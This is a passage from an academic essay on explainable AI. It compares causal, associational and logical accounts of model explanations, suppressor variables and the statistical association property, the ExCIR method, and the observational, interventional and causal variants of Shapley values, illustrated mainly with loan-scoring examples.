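These conditions are much easier to meet in software than among borrowers, where a letter sent with the card might itself improve repayment. An engineer can overwrite the value of one node, let the rest of the calculation proceed and record the output. Grimsley argues in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* that a "surgical" intervention on a deep network is probably impossible, because nobody can disentangle one node's value from the values of all the others. But the number of connections doesn't prevent the intervention, although it does make the result hard to interpret.

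Without the word "cause", the conditions don't settle whether the output depends on the input or the input on the output. The equation y = x + 2 can also be solved for x. For the card-only model, "had the score been 82%, the entry would have been 'card'" looks as good as "had the entry been 'card', the score would have been 82%". This is the flagpole problem again. Some philosophers answer that many inputs usually give the same output, so a change in the output doesn't determine a change in the input. That answer fails for the card-only model, in which each score comes from exactly one input. Buijsman rejects it more generally, because tools for counterfactual explanation can find a single closest input for a desired output, given a measure of distance between inputs.

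Buijsman appeals to the order in which a program runs. The program needs the input before it can compute the output. Overwriting the input changes the output, but overwriting the output partway through a run does not change the input. This gives the right direction, but it raises a problem for his view. Only the program has an order of execution, since the function it computes is just a set of pairs of inputs and outputs. When Buijsman asks what grounds the asymmetry, he suggests relying on causation in the machines that run the program. If so, explanations of outputs get their direction from the causes he wanted to leave out.

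### What the physical computer adds

An applicant's keystrokes change electrical charges in the lender's server and eventually the number on a loan officer's screen. Páez accepts that these ordinary causes are real but doubts that they help explain the model, since nobody could match the electronic events to the network's mathematical operations. He also cites Juan Durán's argument that each run of an algorithm uses a different set of physical components.

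This matters if explaining means tracing a physical process, as it did for Salmon, but much less on Woodward's theory. One can find out whether the card entry makes a difference by changing it and reading the score, without knowing which transistors were involved. Someone can likewise discover that the knob on a gas grill controls the flame without following the gas. Researchers on causal abstraction study when a coarse description of this kind is faithful to a more detailed one. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, applies Pearl's and Woodward's account of causation to machine-learning models. He concludes that counterfactual explanations can identify causes of a model's output, though they don't reliably find all of them. He distinguishes causes of the output from causes in the world.

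Buijsman could answer that the causes are still in the machine, not in the model, and this distinction sometimes matters. Suppose a bug in the lender's web form records every applicant as having no card. A card holder applies and gets a score of 58%. The function still gives 82% for "card", but her answer on the form made no difference to her score. The bug is the right explanation, and an account of the function alone would omit it because the bug is in the form.

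So the answer depends on what is being explained. An applicant who asks why she got her score is asking about a run, a single event at a particular time, and it can be literally true of a run that "this input caused that output". A researcher who wants to know how the model behaves on any working machine is asking about the function, and Buijsman's vocabulary fits that question better.

### Constraints

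To answer questions about models that aren't about any particular run, Buijsman uses Marc Lange's idea of explanation by constraint, as in the case of the 23 strawberries. Buijsman's clearest example concerns three statistical definitions of fairness between groups. For a lender, they would require equal approval rates overall, equal approval rates among people who would repay, and equal refusal rates among people who would default.

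Suppose 90% of one group would repay and 50% of the other, and the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default in each group. Its overall approval rates are then:

- 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% in one group
- 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% in the other

Retraining can't remove this gap while the other two definitions hold, unless the lender approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, which would make its decisions useless. The arithmetic explains why every useful model will violate at least one definition. No program runs from premise to conclusion here, so the order of execution can't give the explanation its direction. Buijsman accepts that different explanations of models may get their direction from different sources.

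He also mentions a theory that deep networks perform well on new cases because training first stores information about the inputs and then compresses it. The theory seems less like a constraint, because someone has to observe whether training includes a compression phase.

### Guarantees from logic

A deduction can also explain a single output. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the model's prediction whatever values the other features take, and that would no longer guarantee it if one dropped any member. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, state the guarantee roughly as follows, where v is the input, c the prediction and α the chosen set of features:

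For every possible input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in α, then f(x) = c.

They illustrate it with a model that returns 1 if "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃" is true, and 0 otherwise. Let x₁ be a secure job, x₂ the premium card, x₃ a guarantor and 1 an approval. An applicant has a secure job but neither a card nor a guarantor, and the model refuses her. The abductive explanation is "no card and no guarantor", and the proof takes two lines:

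1. Without a guarantor, approval requires both a secure job and a card.
2. She has no card, so the model refuses her whatever her job.

Neither value is enough alone, because someone with no card could still have a guarantor, and someone with no guarantor could have both a secure job and a card.

This is close to Hempel's model of explanation, with the function in place of the law. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) spells out the deduction, in which a logical encoding of the model and the chosen feature values together entail the prediction. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) contrasts this strict entailment with statistical correlation. A single exception among the possible inputs refutes the explanation, no matter how rarely that combination of values occurs.

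An abductive explanation isn't causal either, as Salmon's example of the birth control pills shows. Suppose a model predicts "not pregnant" for anyone who is male or takes the pills, and John Jones is male and takes them. "Male" and "takes the pills" each guarantee the prediction, so each is an abductive explanation. Yet the prediction would stay the same if he stopped taking the pills. The definition excludes inputs that aren't needed to guarantee the prediction, but the inputs that remain may still be irrelevant to it, as the pills are here.

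*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) also notes that one prediction can have several abductive explanations. It describes a method for neural networks that starts with all the values in the input and tries to remove them one by one, keeping each one only if the prediction could change without it. For Jones, the explanation would be the pills if the method tried to remove "male" first, and "male" if it tried to remove the pills first. The values that are kept guarantee the prediction within set bounds on the features, but those bounds may allow combinations that no real person has.

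### What a user can check

For most users, the disagreement over the word "cause" makes little practical difference. If an applicant to the lender with the card-only model changes only the card entry and resubmits her form, her score rises by 24 points. Erasmus and colleagues would call the rise the result of a causal process, and Buijsman would call it a mathematical dependence, but they would expect the same number. Páez himself says that users of such local methods know what caused the output, but objects that they still don't understand why. He would judge an explanation by what people can do with it, such as predicting the model's output in new cases. A complete list of weights would satisfy Erasmus and colleagues, but almost no one could use it that way.

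The rerun has to use the same version of the model and the same form as the original decision. Testing the model without the form would miss the bug that recorded everyone as having no card. Reruns can refute a guarantee much more easily than they can confirm one. A single approval would refute the claim that applicants with no card and no guarantor are always refused. But if the application has 30 other yes-or-no entries, confirming the claim by trial would take more than a billion runs, so in practice someone with access to the model's internals has to prove it.

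## What associational explanations can and cannot show

Critics often call explanations "associational" even when they come from editing a model's inputs and recording the effect on its output. Sarpong and Commey hold that most attribution methods compute associational quantities relative to a reference distribution, which is the set of alternative inputs that a method compares with the actual one. Afroogh and colleagues write that if LIME highlights age in a loan decision, it only points to a potential statistical association. (LIME runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and fits a weighted sum to the results.)

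The word "associational" has two meanings. In the ordinary sense, an explanation is associational if it reports that a feature and the target go together, as when a lender tells an applicant that card holders repay more often. Critics also apply the word to any score that doesn't rest on a model of causes in the world, whatever the score measures. LIME's scores are associational only in the critics' sense, because the procedure alters inputs without checking whether a feature is associated with the target. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge this in the same discussion, noting that LIME can highlight a variable that is statistically unrelated to the outcome.

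An "associational" score may not reflect any association. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that it should at least reflect one, and that most popular methods fail this requirement.

### The statistical association property

A feature attribution method has the statistical association property, or SAP, if it gives importance only to features that are associated with the target. In symbols, where eⱼ is the score of feature xⱼ:

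eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ is not independent of y

The condition does not require a method to identify every feature associated with the target, so a method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it. It also applies to each feature separately and concerns the target Y rather than the prediction Ŷ.

Haufe and colleagues argue that people who use explanations assume the highlighted features are related to the target. LIME's developers imagined a doctor who sees that sneezing and headache counted towards a prediction of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. She compares this with what she knows about flu and decides whether to trust the prediction. A radiologist may likewise reject a model if the explanation highlights something unrelated to cancer. Scientists hope that highlighted genes will turn out to be linked to a disease, and hospitals hope that changing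 a highlighted feature will help the patient. If a method can highlight features unrelated to the target, the radiologist may reject a good model, and the scientists may spend years on the wrong gene.

### How an uninformative feature earns its weight

Haufe and colleagues give two small examples. In the simpler one, Example B, the target Y and a nuisance variable X₂ are independent, and the other feature is X₁ = Y − X₂. Rearranging gives Y = X₁ + X₂, so the best model gives each feature a weight of 1 and always predicts Y correctly.

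Suppose Y is 5 and X₂ is 2. Then X₁ is 3, and the model returns 3 + 2 = 5. If X₂ had been 4, X₁ would have been 1, and the model would still have returned 5. The prediction is therefore independent of X₂, although the model gives X₂ the same weight as X₁.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that an intervention on X₂ wouldn't affect the model's output. That is true of an intervention in the world, which also changes X₁. But if only the model's input for X₂ is changed, from 2 to 4, X₁ stays at 3 and the model returns 7. Many explanation tools make such edits, so they assign X₂ as much importance as X₁.

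A feature like X₂, which improves predictions without being associated with the target, is a suppressor variable. It helps because X₁ depends on both Y and X₂, which makes X₁ a collider. Two independent causes of a collider become associated among cases with the same collider value. For instance, whenever X₁ is 3, Y is 3 more than X₂, so knowing both features reveals Y. *cc-Shapley* (2026) defines a suppressor more broadly, as any feature connected to the target by a path that contains a collider. Such a feature may also carry some information about the target by itself.

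Example A is less tidy, because the model can't recover the target perfectly. Y is either −1 or 1, with equal probability. X₁ is Y plus some noise. X₂ is only noise, but it is correlated with the noise in X₁. If the noise has a variance of 0.8 in X₁ and 0.5 in X₂, and the correlation is 0.8, one can find the best model as follows:

1. The standard deviations are about 0.894 and 0.707, so the best estimate of the noise in X₁ is 0.8 × 0.894 / 0.707, or about 1.01, times X₂.
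2. Subtracting this estimate gives X₁ − 1.01 X₂ and reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.29.
3. Rescaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 gives 0.70 X₁ − 0.71 X₂. The model predicts 1 if this sum is positive and −1 otherwise.

The best model is right 87% of the time with X₁ alone and 97% of the time with both features. No model can do better than chance with X₂ alone, yet X₂ has slightly more weight than X₁. Looking only at the highest-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor like X₂ can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*).

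Haufe and colleagues also describe a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but equally common at every age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. Suppose a normal reading is 120 at age 30 and 140 at age 70. A reading of 140 is then high for the younger patient but normal for the older one, so a good model gives older patients a lower risk for the same reading. An explanation of the model would show this effect of age, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that older people are less likely to have the disease.

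### Which methods fail

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for what popular methods return in Example A. With the numbers above, the formulas give:

| Method | What it measures | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the weighted sum per unit change in the input | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Partial dependence plot | Slope of the average output as one input varies and the other keeps its values | 0.70 | −0.71 |
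| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling the input | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error after removing the input | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Pattern | Covariance between the input and the output | Above 0 | 0 |
| M-plot | Average output among cases with the same value of the input | Rises | Flat |

LIME fails because its weights are roughly proportional to the gradient. Integrated gradients and SHAP also give X₂ a score. Observational Shapley values do too, even though they account for the correlation between the features. The change recommended in a counterfactual explanation includes X₂. For a case with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, the nearest point where the prediction flips is about 0.49 lower on X₁ and 0.50 higher on X₂.

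The M-plot is flat for X₂ because cases with a higher X₂ also tend to have a higher X₁, and the two contributions cancel out. Pattern gives X₂ a score of zero for the same reason, as does FIRM, which measures how much the average in the M-plot varies. These methods compare cases as they occur in the data, so they are associational in the ordinary sense. Critics also call LIME and the gradient associational, but both highlight X₂, which has no association with the model's output.

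Haufe and colleagues attribute the failures largely to methods that don't use the data. The model X₁ + X₂ is the best one for Example B, but it would also be the best one for a dataset in which X₁ and X₂ are independent and Y is their sum. In that dataset, X₂ is as informative as X₁. A method that only runs the model can't distinguish the two datasets, so it must either give importance to the suppressor in Example B or give none to an informative feature in the other dataset. Using a simpler model wouldn't help, because this model is already just a sum of two features.

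Experimental results match the formulas. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated images of two classes, knowing which pixels carried information about the class and which carried only a distracting pattern (suppressors). They trained linear classifiers on the images and applied a range of explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and permutation importance. Most of the methods could not distinguish informative pixels from suppressors.

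Developers often test an explanation by removing a highlighted feature, and they count the feature as important if the model gets worse. This check would not catch the error. In Example A, removing X₂ lowers the best possible accuracy from 97% to 87%, so X₂ passes.

*Feature salience* (2026) reports that attributions for image models depended mainly on structural properties of the images that were unrelated to the associations the models had learned and used. Such attributions are a poor guide to both the target and the model.

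### What an auditor needs to see

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends Pattern to more complex models and, as its title suggests, treats assigning importance to a suppressor as a mistake. But this is a mistake only if importance is meant to indicate association with the target. Someone who wants to know which inputs a model uses should be told about suppressors, because the model uses them.

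Suppose a company's aptitude test understates women's ability by five points, and ability is unrelated to sex. The company trains a model to estimate ability from the test result and the applicant's sex. The best model adds five points to women's scores. Changing "woman" to "man" on a form would lower the estimate by five points, but a method with the SAP could not highlight sex, since sex has no association with ability. An auditor who relied on that method would conclude that the model does not use sex. If the rules forbid any use of sex in hiring, she would miss the violation.

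Haufe and colleagues reply that different people need different information, and that no current method serves all of them. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs a list of every feature the model uses. A regulator who learns that a hiring model puts weight on sex needs to know whether the model is exploiting a link between sex and job performance or removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature. In the example, deleting sex from the model would bring back the test's bias, and women would again score lower than equally able men.

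This is good advice for the auditor, but it weakens the claim that the usual purposes of explanation require the SAP. One of those purposes is finding faults in a model, and a model may be faulty because it uses something irrelevant. Suppose a bug makes a lender's predictions rise with the application number, which has nothing to do with repayment. A method with the SAP would have to leave out the application number, but the developer needs to see it. An M-plot would reveal the bug because it shows associations with the prediction. The M-plot satisfies the SAP in Example A only because the model there is good, so its predictions vary with a feature only if the target does.

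The SAP may also be too strict for scientific discovery. Some researchers hope that explanation tools will find interactions between genes that ordinary statistics would miss. Suppose half the population carries one gene variant, half independently carries another, and people get a disease if and only if they carry exactly one of the two. The disease rate is then 50% among both carriers and non-carriers of the first variant, and the same is true of the second. Neither variant is associated with the disease by itself, so a method with the SAP can't highlight either, even though together they determine who gets the disease.

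Such an exact balance would be rare. If only 40% of people carried the second variant, 60% of those with the first would fall ill, compared with 40% of those without it. But Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target either. They say it's unclear what score a slightly informative suppressor should get, and they leave interactions between features to future work.

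The case for the SAP is strongest when people will read a score as a fact about the world, as the doctor did with flu. An explanation of which inputs the model uses should include suppressors, preferably with a note on what each one does.

### Using a true association

People can use a real association with the target to predict new cases that arise in the same way as the old ones, even if they don't know why the association exists. Haufe and colleagues cite a study of an image classifier in which a watermark on some of the pictures was correlated with the class. The watermark was good evidence of the class for pictures from the same source, but it might be worthless for pictures from elsewhere, and users can't tell whether it is from the strength of the association in the original data.

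Associations can also expose proxies and artefacts. Anyone with a table of predictions can compare them with any recorded variable, including one that the model never receives. If a lender's model doesn't take sex as an input but gives women lower scores on average, some input or combination of inputs is acting as a proxy for sex. The comparison doesn't identify the proxy, but it gives the lender a reason to look for it. In the image study, explanation methods helped the researchers find the watermark. Recognising it as an artefact took human knowledge, because statistically it looked like any other useful feature.

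Afroogh and colleagues think that associational attributions can at best provide hints for hypotheses. Even this use depends on the association being real. A gene associated with a disease is a reasonable candidate for an experiment, but a gene that the model uses only to correct another measurement probably isn't.

An association doesn't show which variable influences the other. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. The behaviour is associated with the condition and helps a model detect it, but treating the behaviour doesn't change the condition. The treatment would still lower the model's estimate, so a hospital that judged the treatment by the model's output would think it had worked. The SAP doesn't prevent this error. Haufe and colleagues describe the property as necessary but not sufficient, since symptoms and confounded features can both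 satisfy it.

An association does not show which inputs a model uses. Afroogh and colleagues mention an explanation that made a criminal justice model seem to depend on race, when it probably depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data. That mistake could lead a reformer to target the wrong variable, although a disparity between races might still be real and worth correcting.

### ExCIR

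A recent method called ExCIR, for "Explainability through Correlation Impact Ratio", reports associations openly. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, designed it to be fast and to cope with correlated inputs. It needs only a table of inputs and the model's outputs for them, and it never runs the model on altered inputs. It scores a feature in four steps:

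1. Find the midpoint between the lower and upper quartiles of the feature, and subtract it from every value. Do the same for the model's outputs.
2. For each case, multiply the adjusted feature by the adjusted output. The product is positive if both are above their midpoints or both are below.
3. Add up the products to get N, and add up their sizes, ignoring the signs, to get D.
4. The score is ½ × (1 + N/D).

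A score of 1 means that the feature and the output always fall on the same side of their midpoints, and a score of 0 means that they always fall on opposite sides. If the positive and negative products balance, the score is 0.5, so the strength of the association is the distance from 0.5. Ranking features from the highest score to the lowest would put a feature with a strong negative association below features with no association.

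In Example A, ExCIR gives the suppressor X₂ a neutral score of 0.5, because X₂ has no covariance with the output. But ExCIR can give a high score to a feature that the model ignores. The premium card would score 0.8 for the lender's card-and-job model, because 800 of the 1,000 borrowers have both the card and a secure job or have neither.

Sengupta and colleagues report that ExCIR took 0.17 seconds on a task, compared with about 13 seconds for LIME and 25 for SHAP. Its ranking of the features was close to SHAP's, with a Kendall correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical order. On a problem where the true importance of each feature was known, ExCIR's correlation with it was only 0.29. Across their classification datasets, accuracy averaged 62% with only ExCIR's top eight features, compared with 73% to 77% with the other methods' top eight. Possible reasons are that ExCIR misses suppressors,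 which a model needs for its accuracy, and that ranking from high to low leaves out features with strong negative associations.

ExCIR also fails in ways expected of a correlation. In a test with confounding, two features scored 0.997 and 0.999, and Sengupta and colleagues say the confounding distorted the rankings. They conclude that ExCIR "explains associations, not causes". In another test, the output rose and fell in a wave as one feature increased. ExCIR scored that feature 0.0046, which they count as a failure to detect the relationship. By their own formula, however, a missed relationship should score about 0.5, and 0.0046 would mean an almost perfect negative association. The number may come from a different version of the score.

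Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026) claim in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* that ExCIR ranks features in the same order as their squared correlation with the output, provided the features have the same spread. They also connect it to mutual information, a general measure of statistical dependence. But their printed formula doesn't multiply feature values by output values. It compares the feature's average with the output's average, relative to how widely both are spread. A feature identical to the output would therefore score 0, while an unrelated feature with an average of 10 would score 0.96 if the output had an average of 0 and both had a variance of 1. The claimed properties can't hold for this formula, so anyone who uses ExCIR should check whether the software computes the printed formula or a different one.

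With the 2025 formula, a score of 0.8 for income would let a lender say that higher predictions mostly went with higher incomes among the applicants in its data. An applicant would still need the model to be rerun with a higher income on her form to find out whether that change would raise her prediction.

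## Shapley values under an associational and a causal reading

SHAP, unlike ExCIR, runs the model on altered inputs. But its scores don't always show what would happen if an applicant changed an entry on her form, because several different calculations are called SHAP. All of them use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members.

Suppose Ann would earn 60 working alone and Ben would earn 20, but together they earn 100. If Ann starts and Ben joins her, she adds 60 and he adds 40. If Ben starts, he adds 20 and she adds 80. Averaging over the two orders gives Ann 70 and Ben 30. For n members, the share of member i is

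φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders in which the members could join, S is the set of members who joined before i, and v(S) is what that set would earn by itself.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all of these properties: the shares add up to the total, a member who never adds anything gets nothing, two members who always add the same amount get equal shares, and the shares in a combination of two games are the same combination of the shares in each. To explain a prediction, one treats the features as the members and divides among them the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

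The theorem doesn't settle what v(S) should be for a model. Ben can stay at home, but most models need a value for every input. Whoever explains the prediction therefore has to average over the features outside S, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, distinguish two ways to do it:

- The observational version uses v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average prediction among people who share the applicant's values for the features in S.
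- The interventional version uses v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. One copies the applicant's values for the features in S onto many blank forms, fills in the remaining entries from randomly chosen people, and averages the model's predictions.

Other writers call the observational version "conditional" or "on-manifold", and the interventional version "marginal" or "off-manifold". The two versions give the same scores if the features are independent of each other, but features seldom are.

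### A feature that the model doesn't read

Suppose a lender's score is f = 2 × x₁, where x₁ is the applicant's income. The application form also records a second feature, x₂, which the model ignores. Both features are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their averages, and their correlation is 0.8. An applicant is one standard deviation below average on both, so her score is −2, compared with an average of 0.

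| Features in S | Interventional v(S) | Observational v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | −2 | −2 |
| x₂ | 0 | −1.6 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |

The two versions differ only when x₂ is known and x₁ isn't. People with her value of x₂ have an average income of −0.8, so their average score is −1.6. If we instead set x₂ to −1 and draw incomes from randomly chosen people, the average score stays at 0.

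In the interventional version, x₁ (income) adds −2 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so their Shapley values are −2 and 0. In the observational version, x₁ adds −2 if it comes first and −0.4 if it comes second, which averages to −1.2. The other feature, x₂, adds −1.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to −0.8. That is 40% of the total, even though the model never uses x₂.

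Observational values can look odder than this. If the applicant had the same income but an x₂ of +1, her observational values would be −2.8 for income and +0.8 for x₂. Her score would still be −2, but people with a high x₂ usually earn more, so her income would be further below what one would expect.

Associational Shapley values also depend on which columns are in the table. Without x₂, income would get the full −2. If the lender added an exact copy of x₂, income would get −0.93, while x₂ and its copy, which the model doesn't read, would get −0.53 each, together more than half of the credit. A lender could therefore make income look less important by adding such columns.

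Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with the observational formula. That formula is hard to compute, so they assumed the features were independent and used the interventional formula as an approximation in their software. A user could therefore get a different quantity from the software than the one defined.

### Editing the form or changing the person

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the approximation is itself the right calculation. They distinguish a person's real features from the model's input entries. Schooling may affect income in the world, but overwriting the schooling entry doesn't change the income entry. The explainer should therefore draw the other entries from their usual joint distribution, without conditioning on the overwritten ones. This keeps the other entries' dependence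 on one another and removes only their dependence on the overwritten ones. It requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world.

They also tested both versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and the interventional values had smaller errors. But they measured error against the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which for a linear model is the interventional Shapley value. The test therefore shows that the software computes this quantity well, but not whether people should want it.

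In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) use the same formula, E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], but they take do(X_S = x_S) to mean changing the person's real features. If changing one feature would change another, the model's average prediction has to reflect that. They call the results causal Shapley values because "interventional" already had another meaning.

The applicant's scores now depend on what x₂ is. If x₂ is years of schooling, and schooling affects income, giving everyone her schooling would lower their average income to −0.8 and their average score to −1.6, as in the observational column. If x₂ is the rent she pays, and income affects rent, changing people's rent would not change their incomes. The same is true if x₂ is her sister's income, which resembles hers because they grew up in the same family. In both cases v({x₂}) is 0, as in the interventional column.

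| Version | x₁ (income) | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −2 | 0 |
| Observational | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Causal, x₂ affects income (schooling) | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Causal, income affects x₂ (rent) | −2 | 0 |
| Causal, shared cause (sister's income) | −2 | 0 |

The observational version can't distinguish schooling from rent, since the data are the same in both cases. It would give rent −0.8 even though changing her rent, or just the entry for it, would not change her score.

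The causal values match the observational ones exactly for schooling only because the model uses a single feature. If the score were 2x₁ + x₂ and schooling affected income, the interventional values for income and schooling would be −2 and −1, the observational values −1.6 and −1.4, and the causal values −1.2 and −1.8. Causal and observational values always agree in one case, when all the features influence each other. Heskes and colleagues give the example of obesity and sleep apnoea, each of which can worsen the other.

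One can also split a causal Shapley value into a direct effect, which comes from the feature's own entry in the model's input, and an indirect effect, which comes through other features. Schooling's value of −0.8 is entirely indirect. Heskes and colleagues object to interventional Shapley values because these measure only direct effects, so a root cause such as a genetic marker may get no credit even if it strongly affects the features the model uses.

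Heskes and colleagues' main example is a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. The interventional values are nearly the same for both days and attribute the predictions mostly to temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The causal values, which treat the season as a cause of the weather, credit both season and temperature and differ between the two days. Heskes and colleagues think this is closer to how people explain things, because people compare what happened with what is normal in the circumstances. They leave the question of whether users agree to later studies.

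In 2019, Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat proposed another way to use causal knowledge. Their asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If schooling affects income, schooling always comes first and gets −1.6, while income gets −0.4. This gives the root cause credit for everything that follows from it and can make the scores unstable. Heskes and colleagues show this instability with a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes". When the prediction is 1, each feature gets ¼. If someone places one feature before the other in the causal order but gives it no effect on the other, the asymmetric values change to 0 and ½, while the ordinary causal values stay at ¼ each.

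Causal Shapley values estimate a feature's effect on the prediction, although Heskes and colleagues sometimes write as if the values estimated its effect on the target. The two effects can be very different. With the card-only model from the first section, a secure job would raise an applicant's expected score by 14 points but her chance of repaying by 40.

### Should an unread feature get credit?

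Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that Shapley's theorem picks out one way to divide the earnings of a given game, but there are many ways to turn a model into a game. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer one version of SHAP to another. Under the theorem, a member who never adds anything to v gets nothing, but the observational v does change when x₂ becomes known. They instead propose a rule about f, called Dummy, which gives a feature a score of zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Of the two versions, only the interventional one satisfies this rule.

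They found the same problem in a model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the observational method gave non-zero scores to the other seven as well. They warn that this could mislead a fairness analysis, because a company that left a prohibited feature out of its model could still appear to have used it.

Chen and colleagues see a use for the same behavior, because an observational score can reveal proxies for a sensitive feature that the developers left out of the model. They admit that simply checking for correlations would also reveal these proxies. That check seems preferable, since it doesn't produce a score that people could mistake for evidence that the model uses the sensitive feature as an input.

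Observational values are also hard to estimate. Suppose nobody else in the lender's raw records has exactly this applicant's income or exactly her x₂. The average score among people who share either value is then just her own, −2, so each feature gets −1, however the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi tried averaging over people with similar values instead. That helped, but the attributions varied with how similar the people had to be, and there was no clear way to choose the degree of similarity.

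Baseline Shapley replaces missing features with the values of one chosen reference case, such as a typical applicant. Averaging the results over many randomly chosen reference cases gives the interventional values. Using a single reference case makes the question more specific ("why did she score lower than him?"), but someone has to justify the choice of that case.

### Impossible inputs

The usual argument against the interventional version is that it tests the model on inputs that don't or can't occur. A form might combine the applicant's age of 22 with someone else's 30 years of employment. The model's output for that form goes into the average used to explain her score, even if it is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues attribute the objection to Frye and his co-authors.

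This happens often when features are strongly correlated. In the income example, setting x₁ to −1 and drawing x₂ from everyone would put x₂ above +1 on about 16% of the forms. Among real people with that income, only about one in 740 would have such a high x₂. These unlikely combinations do no harm in the example because the model ignores x₂, but a neural network that used both features could make badly wrong predictions for them.

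Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independent features may give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They estimate how the unknown features depend on the known ones and use this to draw realistic values for the unknown features. Janzing and colleagues consider this improvement misguided because the observational formula defines the wrong quantity, however well it is estimated. For linear models, I think the explanations are "very wrong" only if the observational formula is taken to define the correct explanation. The interventional value for x₁ is exactly how much the score would change if the income entry moved from the average to −1.

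Suppose two yes-or-no features always match each other. One lender's model copies the first feature and another's copies the second, so every real applicant gets the same score from both. The observational values are also the same for both models, and split the credit equally between the features. The interventional values give all of the credit to the feature that each model uses, so they distinguish the models only by how they score impossible applicants, whose two features differ.

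An observational explanation would not show that the models differ. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user plans to do. The difference may seem irrelevant to someone who wants to know why real applicants get their scores, but it matters to an applicant who might change one entry and not the other, and to a lender whose future customers may not follow the old pattern.

Relying on impossible inputs also makes it possible to cheat. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, in a paper discussed below, note earlier research showing that people can manipulate such explanations to hide a model's bias. For example, a lender could build a model that uses sex when an application looks realistic and a harmless feature when it doesn't. If most of the applications that the explanation tool makes up look unrealistic, sex will get a low score.

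Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, reject both the associational and the causal version of Shapley values for general use. They argue that Shapley values have mathematical properties that people may not expect of an explanation, and that dividing up a payout doesn't match what people want explanations for. They would use Shapley values only in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

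The model that returns 1 when exactly one of two features is "yes" supports their view. Because the features are independent, the observational and interventional versions agree, and each feature gets ¼. Changing either feature alone would turn the prediction from 1 to 0, but a user could not infer this from either version's scores. In a linear model, by contrast, an interventional value has a simple meaning, as the income entry shows.

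### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues reply that the two versions serve different purposes, so having both isn't a flaw. Interventional values are "true to the model", and observational values are "true to the data". They support this with three applications, all of which use linear models or the closely related logistic regression.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict whether people would die within five years, using records of 25,535 people from an American health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index no importance. Observational Shapley values gave it some, and gave relatively less to the features the model used, because body mass index is correlated with them.

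The loan test used records from LendingClub, a site where people lend to each other. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by their interventional and observational Shapley values. Following each ranking in order, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time, and recorded the model's predicted log odds of default (a measure of how likely default is). The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. Following the observational ranking meant changing some features that had little or no effect on the prediction.

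The interventional version had a built-in advantage in this test. For a model that is linear in the log odds, the interventional score for a feature is exactly the change that results from setting that feature to its average, so an observational ranking could at best have tied. The test is still fair if applicants want to know which entries to change, but it measures the model's prediction, not whether anyone would repay. No applicants took part, and real applicants couldn't set their age to the average.

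In the third application, on scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues took measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. They simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus some noise. They trained a model with the Lasso, a method that gives most features a weight of zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once with observational values and once with interventional ones. Both rankings found more of the 40 genes than a random ranking would, and the observational one found more than the interventional one.

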